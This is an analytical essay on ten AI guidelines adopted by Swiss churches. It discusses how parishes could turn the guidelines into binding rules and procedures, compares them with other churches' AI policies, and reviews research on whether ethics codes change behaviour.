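How much the promise means depends on who "we" are. Kathpress prints the sentence with the words "the Swiss churches", which makes it a promise by five organisations, and a church member can ask them in two years what has come of it. Four days later fxneumann, who links to the guidelines' website, gave it as "We shape the AI revolution together". That "we" could mean everybody, in which case no particular organisation would be responsible for keeping the promise. The Kathpress version is probably the official one, since Kathpress put all ten sentences in quotation marks.

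The five church bodies decide what happens in their own offices, confirmation classes and hospital visits, even if, in a country of nine million people, they will not decide what AI companies build next. Acting "together" could save them a lot of work. If 1,000 parishes each spent five hours reading the same provider's contract, that would take 5,000 hours, more than two and a half years of full-time work, and many of the readers would be volunteers without legal training. A joint office could have a lawyer read the contract properly in two weeks and publish the result for everyone.

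Hospital chaplaincy is another reason for the churches to act together, because chaplains of different confessions often work in one team. If the Catholic chaplain is allowed to use a transcription program and her Reformed colleague is not, a patient's protection depends on who is on duty.

### Principles, rules and procedures

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules from principles in *The Model of Rules* (1967). A rule settles every case it applies to, while a principle is a reason for a decision that can be outweighed by other reasons. A parish also needs procedures, which set out who does what and when.

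The Sunday collection shows the difference between a principle, a rule and a procedure. "We handle donations honestly" is a principle, and a dishonest usher could agree with it for years. "Two people count the money" is a rule. Under the procedure, the usher and a council member count the money in the vestry straight after the service and sign a slip, which the treasurer compares with the bank statement at the end of the month.

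The first nine guidelines are principles, and the tenth is a promise. "Truth needs checking and transparency" comes closest to a rule, but it leaves open which texts need checking. The explanations also contain a rule, a ban on entering pastoral confidences. The table shows rules that a parish could develop from each guideline's headline sentence. These are suggestions and do not come from the signatories, except for the ban, which fits best under the seventh guideline.

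| Guideline | A possible rule | A possible procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Humans and machines | A chatbot on the parish website introduces itself as a program | The webmaster tests the greeting after each update |
| 2. Bodily experience | No chatbot replaces a visit | The visiting group looks every month for people nobody has seen |
| 3. Personal formation | Confirmation candidates write their statement of faith without AI | The teacher sets aside an hour of class for it |
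| 4. Who writes history | The council votes before the office adopts an AI tool | The secretary also presents a way of managing without it |
| 5. Truth | Somebody compares AI text with a second source | The editor initials the proof |
| 6. Having a say | Staff comment before a purchase | They get the proposal two weeks before the vote |
| 7. More than data | No pastoral confidences in any AI system | The office manager checks the mail program's AI settings twice a year |
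| 8. Ecology | No AI video where a photograph would do | The environmental group lists the year's videos |
| 9. Digital power | The parish can leave a provider and take its data along | The treasurer reads the contract before renewing it |
| 10. Together | Neighbouring congregations share their list of tested programs | One named person keeps the list up to date |

A small parish will not manage all ten guidelines. It could reasonably start with the fifth and seventh, because the harm from ignoring them is hard to undo. A newspaper that has picked up a false statement will not print the correction as prominently, and nobody can take back confidential information once it has reached an AI provider.

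### Who can make a rule binding

In the Roman Catholic Church, a bishop makes law for his own diocese. The bishop of Basel or Chur could therefore issue an order on AI like the one in the German diocese of Augsburg. The Bishops' Conference could issue one for the whole country only where canon law provides for it or Rome gives a special mandate. It would also need a two-thirds majority and Rome's approval of the text. Even a diocesan order might not cover all office staff. In most cantons the parish corporation, a public-law body, employs the secretary, so its council would have to adopt the same rule.

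In a Reformed cantonal church, the synod can write a rule into church law, or the executive council can issue it as a regulation. A parish council can instruct its staff. Preaching is a special case because the Reformed churches traditionally leave pastors free to interpret the Bible for their congregations. A council can forbid its pastor to upload the membership list, but it would probably overstep its powers by forbidding her to ask a chatbot for a sermon outline.

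The Christian Catholic Church can put the guidelines into practice most directly, since one decision of its national synod can reach every parish. Free churches differ widely. Many are associations under the Civil Code, and their leaders or members can adopt a rule in an evening. The Salvation Army has a chain of command, so its headquarters could adopt one for every post. The SEA has no congregations to instruct, but it can write a template for others to copy.

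Article 321d of the Code of Obligations lets private employers, including free churches and many church charities, issue general instructions on how staff do their work. Volunteers, who put the newsletter together in many parishes, have no employment contract, so a parish has to get their agreement, for example by asking them to sign the rules before they receive a login.

A binding order can also ensure that people have a say, as the sixth guideline demands. According to fxneumann, the diocese of Augsburg must obtain the consent of its staff representatives before it introduces a high-risk AI system, even where the church's general law on staff representation does not require it. The order also includes a reminder that they must agree to systems that could be used to monitor employees. When the diocese later audits a system, however, it has to consult them about the effects on staff only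 "where applicable". This is a weakness, because staff often notice how a program affects their work only after using it for some months.

### The working paper behind the Evangelical Alliance's advice

The SEA had done the most visible preparatory work of the five signatories. The paper it supported in 2025 runs to 78 pages, according to Insights' *Evangelical Report Calls for Ethics to Guide Artificial Intelligence*. Seven people wrote it, including theologians, software engineers, computer scientists, a business consultant and a futurist. They argue that Christians should not fear AI or turn away from it, but help set limits so that it serves people. Jesus.ch describes this as an alternative to both enthusiasm and the fear that a superintelligence will one day control humanity. The group wanted to provide basic knowledge and raise important questions, only some of which it claimed to answer.

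Wolf and colleagues wrote for congregations, their agencies and their staff throughout the German-speaking area, so the paper could not go far into Swiss church law. Because few parish councils will read 78 pages, the group has also issued a short version of the theological part and the leaflet, which lists data to keep out of AI.

As Christian Daily International notes, the paper warned that "Pandora's box" cannot be closed. The fourth guideline, which the SEA signed a year and a half later, denies that technology writes history. The two statements are compatible if the first means that nobody can undo the invention of AI and the second that people still choose how to use it. A parish council that hears only the warning may conclude that there is nothing to decide.

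Parts of the paper's description of church life dated quickly. When it came out in March 2025, Jesus.ch still found few forward-looking uses of AI in the churches. By September 2026, many Reformed pastors in French-speaking Switzerland were using AI for biblical research. The ethical advice has aged better, but any list of tools and tasks needs a review date. In its 2025 guideline, the EKKW, the Protestant church of Kurhessen-Waldeck in Germany, says it intends to evaluate the text regularly because the technology is moving so fast, and it treats staff training as a core task.

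### A traffic light for the parish newsletter

Simeon Stiefel of the SEA called his workshop for the Zurich conference "A traffic-light system for the church: from guardrail to prototype". The Evangelisch-reformierte Kirche Schweiz announced it without explaining how he assigns the colours. In such schemes, green usually means that staff may go ahead, yellow that they may do so under conditions, and red that they must not. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems in a similar way, mainly by use. It forbids a few uses, attaches strict duties to others, such as selecting job applicants, and leaves most alone.

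Colours for a parish could follow from three simple tests, which are an illustration and not Stiefel's criteria:

1. If the task involves pastoral confidences or is meant to deceive, it is red.
2. If readers expect somebody's own thoughts, or if an unnoticed mistake could hurt someone, it is yellow, and a second person has to look at the result.
3. Everything else is green, and the person who uses the program does the proofreading.

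A hypothetical Reformed parish publishes a monthly newsletter with 20 items. The secretary gives each item its own colour. A single colour for the whole newsletter would be useless because one obituary would turn it red.

Eleven items are green, mostly notices of concerts and lunches that the program writes from the date and place she supplies. A drawing of a candle for the back page is also green.

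Seven items are yellow. Two are Portuguese translations, which a parishioner from Porto reads before they go out. A council member checks the three dates in an article on the history of the church bell against the archive. The report on the meeting about selling the rectory goes to one person from each side of the quarrel. For the list of people turning 80, the program makes only the layout. The secretary then types in the names, and a colleague compares them with the register. The pastor writes her column and then has the program shorten it. The seventh item is an appeal for donations, where a wrong account number would be expensive.

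Two items are red. One is the obituary of a man whose widow talked to the pastor about her marriage. The pastor writes it without AI and shows it to her. The other is a lifelike picture of this summer's camp, which someone proposed generating because nobody had taken photographs. The newsletter appears without a picture of the camp.

The second reader helps mostly with the yellow items. Suppose the program puts a factual mistake into one item in 20, and a careful reader catches four mistakes out of five. Without checking, the chance of at least one mistake among the 18 items made with AI is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. After one reading, each item has a 1% chance of still being wrong, and the chance for the whole newsletter falls to 17%. A second reading of only the seven yellow items lowers that only to 12%, but in the yellow items, where a mistake would do harm, the chance falls from about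 7% to just over 1%. The gain would be smaller if both readers tend to miss the same things.

Such a scheme can fail if every yellow item has to wait for the next council meeting, because the secretary will soon colour everything green or stop mentioning the program. She needs one named person who can answer within a day. The council should also write down why it chose each colour, so that its successors can tell when the reason no longer applies. A scheme that strictly follows the signatories has to mark live captions for a deaf parishioner's pastoral conversation as red, unless the church has first adopted an exception.

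### How other churches have written their rules

Other churches have also had to decide how much detail to put into a common text. Kenny recounts that in June 2025 the World Council of Churches declared that five principles from its existing communication strategy apply to AI as they do to all its communications: inclusion, accessibility, equality, respect and accountability. Reusing existing principles avoids a good deal of argument, but a communications office rarely has to consider what AI may do in pastoral care, such as at a deathbed.

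The Evangelische Agentur, an agency of the Hanover church (Landeskirche Hannovers), published twelve rules in July 2026, arranged in three groups. A rule consists of a core sentence followed by an explanation and examples. One rule is to use as little data as possible, but not at the expense of fairness and security. A church that deletes its applicants' ages, for instance, can no longer find out whether its software rejects older people more often.

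The general AI guideline of the Evangelische Landeskirche in Württemberg, from August 2025, covers every AI system in the church's official work, including AI functions inside ordinary programs, such as automatic summaries in a mail program. Anyone who plans to introduce AI in their area should involve the people affected early, plan it with them and settle who is responsible for what. Confidential information may go into an AI system only if the provider meets certain conditions. This is less strict than the Swiss ban but takes more work, because somebody has to check the provider.

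The EU's Catholic bishops addressed a different audience, the EU itself. In a declaration of 19 October 2026 containing eight principles, they asked it to give human dignity priority in its legislation and to prevent AI from becoming a source of discrimination, exclusion or manipulation, Kathpress reports.

The ten rules for the digital world, the subject of Sarah Spiekermann's lecture in Zurich, come from outside the church administrations. The text published by Universität Innsbruck is addressed to individuals and institutions and encourages them to spell out the rules for their own roles. Besides the rules on humanity, nature and data, two more resemble Swiss guidelines. One is to make room for leisure and "analogue" encounters, which is close to the second guideline. The other is to preserve social and democratic skills, which relates to the third and sixth. As with the other three rules,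 the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

| Text | Addressee | Binding force | Most concrete part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss guidelines (October 2026) | Church leaders, also the public | Official position, no sanctions | Ban on entering pastoral confidences |
| EU bishops, as reported by Kathpress (October 2026) | EU institutions | None, an appeal | Demands on legislation |
| Landeskirche Hannovers (July 2026) | Church staff | Working rules | Examples from daily work |
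| Evangelische Landeskirche in Württemberg (August 2025) | Staff; associated institutions by invitation | Internal guideline | Conditions for providers |
| EKKW (2025) | Church staff | Internal guideline | Applications to law, communication, education and preaching |
| Augsburg order, as reported by fxneumann (October 2026) | Diocesan staff | Church law | List of approved systems |
| Ten rules, Universität Innsbruck | Individuals and institutions | None | Ten short imperatives |

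A text can be more precise when it addresses a narrower group. Augsburg has one bishop and one IT department, so it can keep a list of programs. The Swiss signatories needed wording that suits both a Catholic diocese and a free church with 60 members, and no list of programs would have suited both. They could still borrow Hanover's format by adding two examples under each guideline. This would leave the common text unchanged and give parish secretaries something to compare their own cases with.

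### Whether such texts change what people do

The German survey DiRK 2026 gives a first indication of how guidelines relate to church practice. According to idw, its director found that the churches had no strategy for generative AI. Some German churches, including Kurhessen-Waldeck and Württemberg, already had guidelines by then, so these had not given the churches as a whole a strategy. However, the survey cannot show whether employees in those two churches behave differently from the rest.

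Better evidence may come from the German Catholic data protection supervisors. Four of the five are asking randomly selected church institutions which AI applications they use to process personal data and where they still need to act, fxneumann reports. Random selection avoids the usual problem of hearing mainly from enthusiasts, but institutions may be reluctant to tell their supervisor that they have broken the rules.

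Thomas Schlag interviewed 20 church leaders in Switzerland and found the most reserve towards AI in the parish councils, according to reformiert.'s *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Kirche* (2026). Twenty interviews are too few to measure how common this is, but if it holds widely, the people who can adopt rules for a parish are more hesitant than many of the pastors who already use AI programs. A hesitant council may forbid AI altogether, or it may put the subject off, leaving staff to go on using whatever they like on their private accounts.

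The best-known experiment on codes of ethics in computing found that telling people to consider a code did not change their decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short cases, such as whether to report a problem or how much user data to collect. They told only some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the leading society of computer scientists.

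The developers may already have known what the code would recommend. They also answered on paper, without a deadline or an angry boss, so the result does not show that a code is useless to someone who needs support for an unpopular decision. A parish secretary who refuses to use a chatbot to type up confidential notes can point to the signatories' ban, and her pastor will find it harder to overrule her than if she cited only her own unease.

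The press called the guidelines the "ten commandments", and another experiment tested whether recalling the biblical Ten Commandments reduces cheating. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* that students who had just tried to recall them cheated less in a paid test than students who had recalled ten books. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) then had 25 laboratories repeat the experiment. In the main analysis, with 4,674 participants, those who had recalled the commandments reported solving slightly more problems than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Reminding people of a moral text seems to have little effect by itself.

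Enforcement looks more promising. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño (2010), combined three decades of research on unethical choices at work. Simply having a code of conduct made no detectable difference after accounting for other influences, but people in organisations that enforced their code made fewer unethical choices. Some of this link may run the other way, since honest organisations are probably keener to enforce their codes.

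*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Michael Madaio and colleagues, 2020) describes how 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies helped design a fairness checklist for AI developers. Attention to fairness had often depended on committed individuals. The practitioners thought a checklist could give such people backing, but only if it fitted the way their teams already worked. A parish can apply this by adding the AI check to the proof sheet its newsletter editor already uses.

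### Are the principles too vague to matter?

Luke Munn argues in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022) that most AI principles are meaningless because anyone can interpret them to suit themselves, and toothless because nothing happens to those who ignore them. Several of the Swiss guidelines are open to this criticism. For example, the seller of a program that scores church members could endorse "People are more than their data" and explain that the score is only one piece of information among many. The program's critics could endorse the same guideline, so it would not settle a dispute between them.

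Agreement on such words is also common. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich examined 84 documents and found transparency in 73 of them. Only 14 dealt with sustainability and 13 with dignity. The Swiss text is therefore more distinctive in its foundation and its eighth guideline than in its call for transparency.

Brent Mittelstadt explains the problem more precisely in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Medical ethics also starts from a few broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional tradition, know from experience how to apply the principles and can lose their licence. He finds that AI developers lack all of this. Pastors resemble doctors in most of these respects. They have duties towards the person in front of them and centuries of practice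 with confidential conversations, and a church can discipline them. They lack only experience with the new tools. A broad principle is therefore more likely to guide practice among pastors than in a software company.

Defenders of guidelines reply that shared principles can prepare the way for binding rules, as some have done. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven non-binding requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them in its preamble and turns several, such as human oversight and transparency, into legal duties. In Switzerland, the Academy of Medical Sciences issues ethical guidelines that have no legal force of their own, but the Swiss Medical Association has written many of them into its professional code, which its members have to follow.

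Most of the 84 documents that Jobin and her colleagues collected never became law. In both successes described above, a second body with the power to bind people took up the text. The Swiss guidelines will need a cantonal synod, a bishop or an employer to do the same. Companies can also use voluntary principles to hold off legislation, as Ben Wagner warned in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). The churches have less to gain from delaying a law, since they do not sell AI. But a parish council can do something similar, though milder, if it endorses the guidelines at one meeting and considers the subject dealt with.

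### Reactions since October

Most of the early coverage was friendly and focused on the churches' agreement. Réformés.ch called the text an ecumenical declaration, and Métreau wrote that evangelicals, Protestants and Catholics stood united in the face of AI. Such agreement is newsworthy given Switzerland's religious history, but because of this focus, few reporters examined what the individual sentences require.

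The specialist press treated the guidelines differently from binding rules. The blog fxneumann printed the ten sentences in October without comment. A week later it went through the Augsburg order paragraph by paragraph, praising the role of the staff representatives and pointing out the gap in the audits. A lawyer or data protection officer can test such an order against cases, but would find little to test in "Having a say must stay protected".

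The Christian magazine *Christianisme Aujourd'hui*, which had published Métreau's article, has since set rules for its use of AI. On 19 November it told readers which tasks it gives to AI and why humans write its articles. Schmidt (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle et presse chrétienne*, presents these rules as the magazine's own, and there is no evidence that the guidelines prompted them. But they provide the kind of detail that the ten guidelines leave to others. They are specific enough that a reader who finds a machine-written article in the magazine can object that the editors broke their own rule.

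The October reports name no diocese, cantonal church or congregation that has turned the guidelines into binding rules. Adoption so soon would have been surprising, because cantonal synods often meet only twice a year and their members usually have to receive proposals weeks in advance. The Reformed churches' first realistic opportunity is at the synods of 2027. A parish council or the leaders of a free church can take up the matter at their next meeting.
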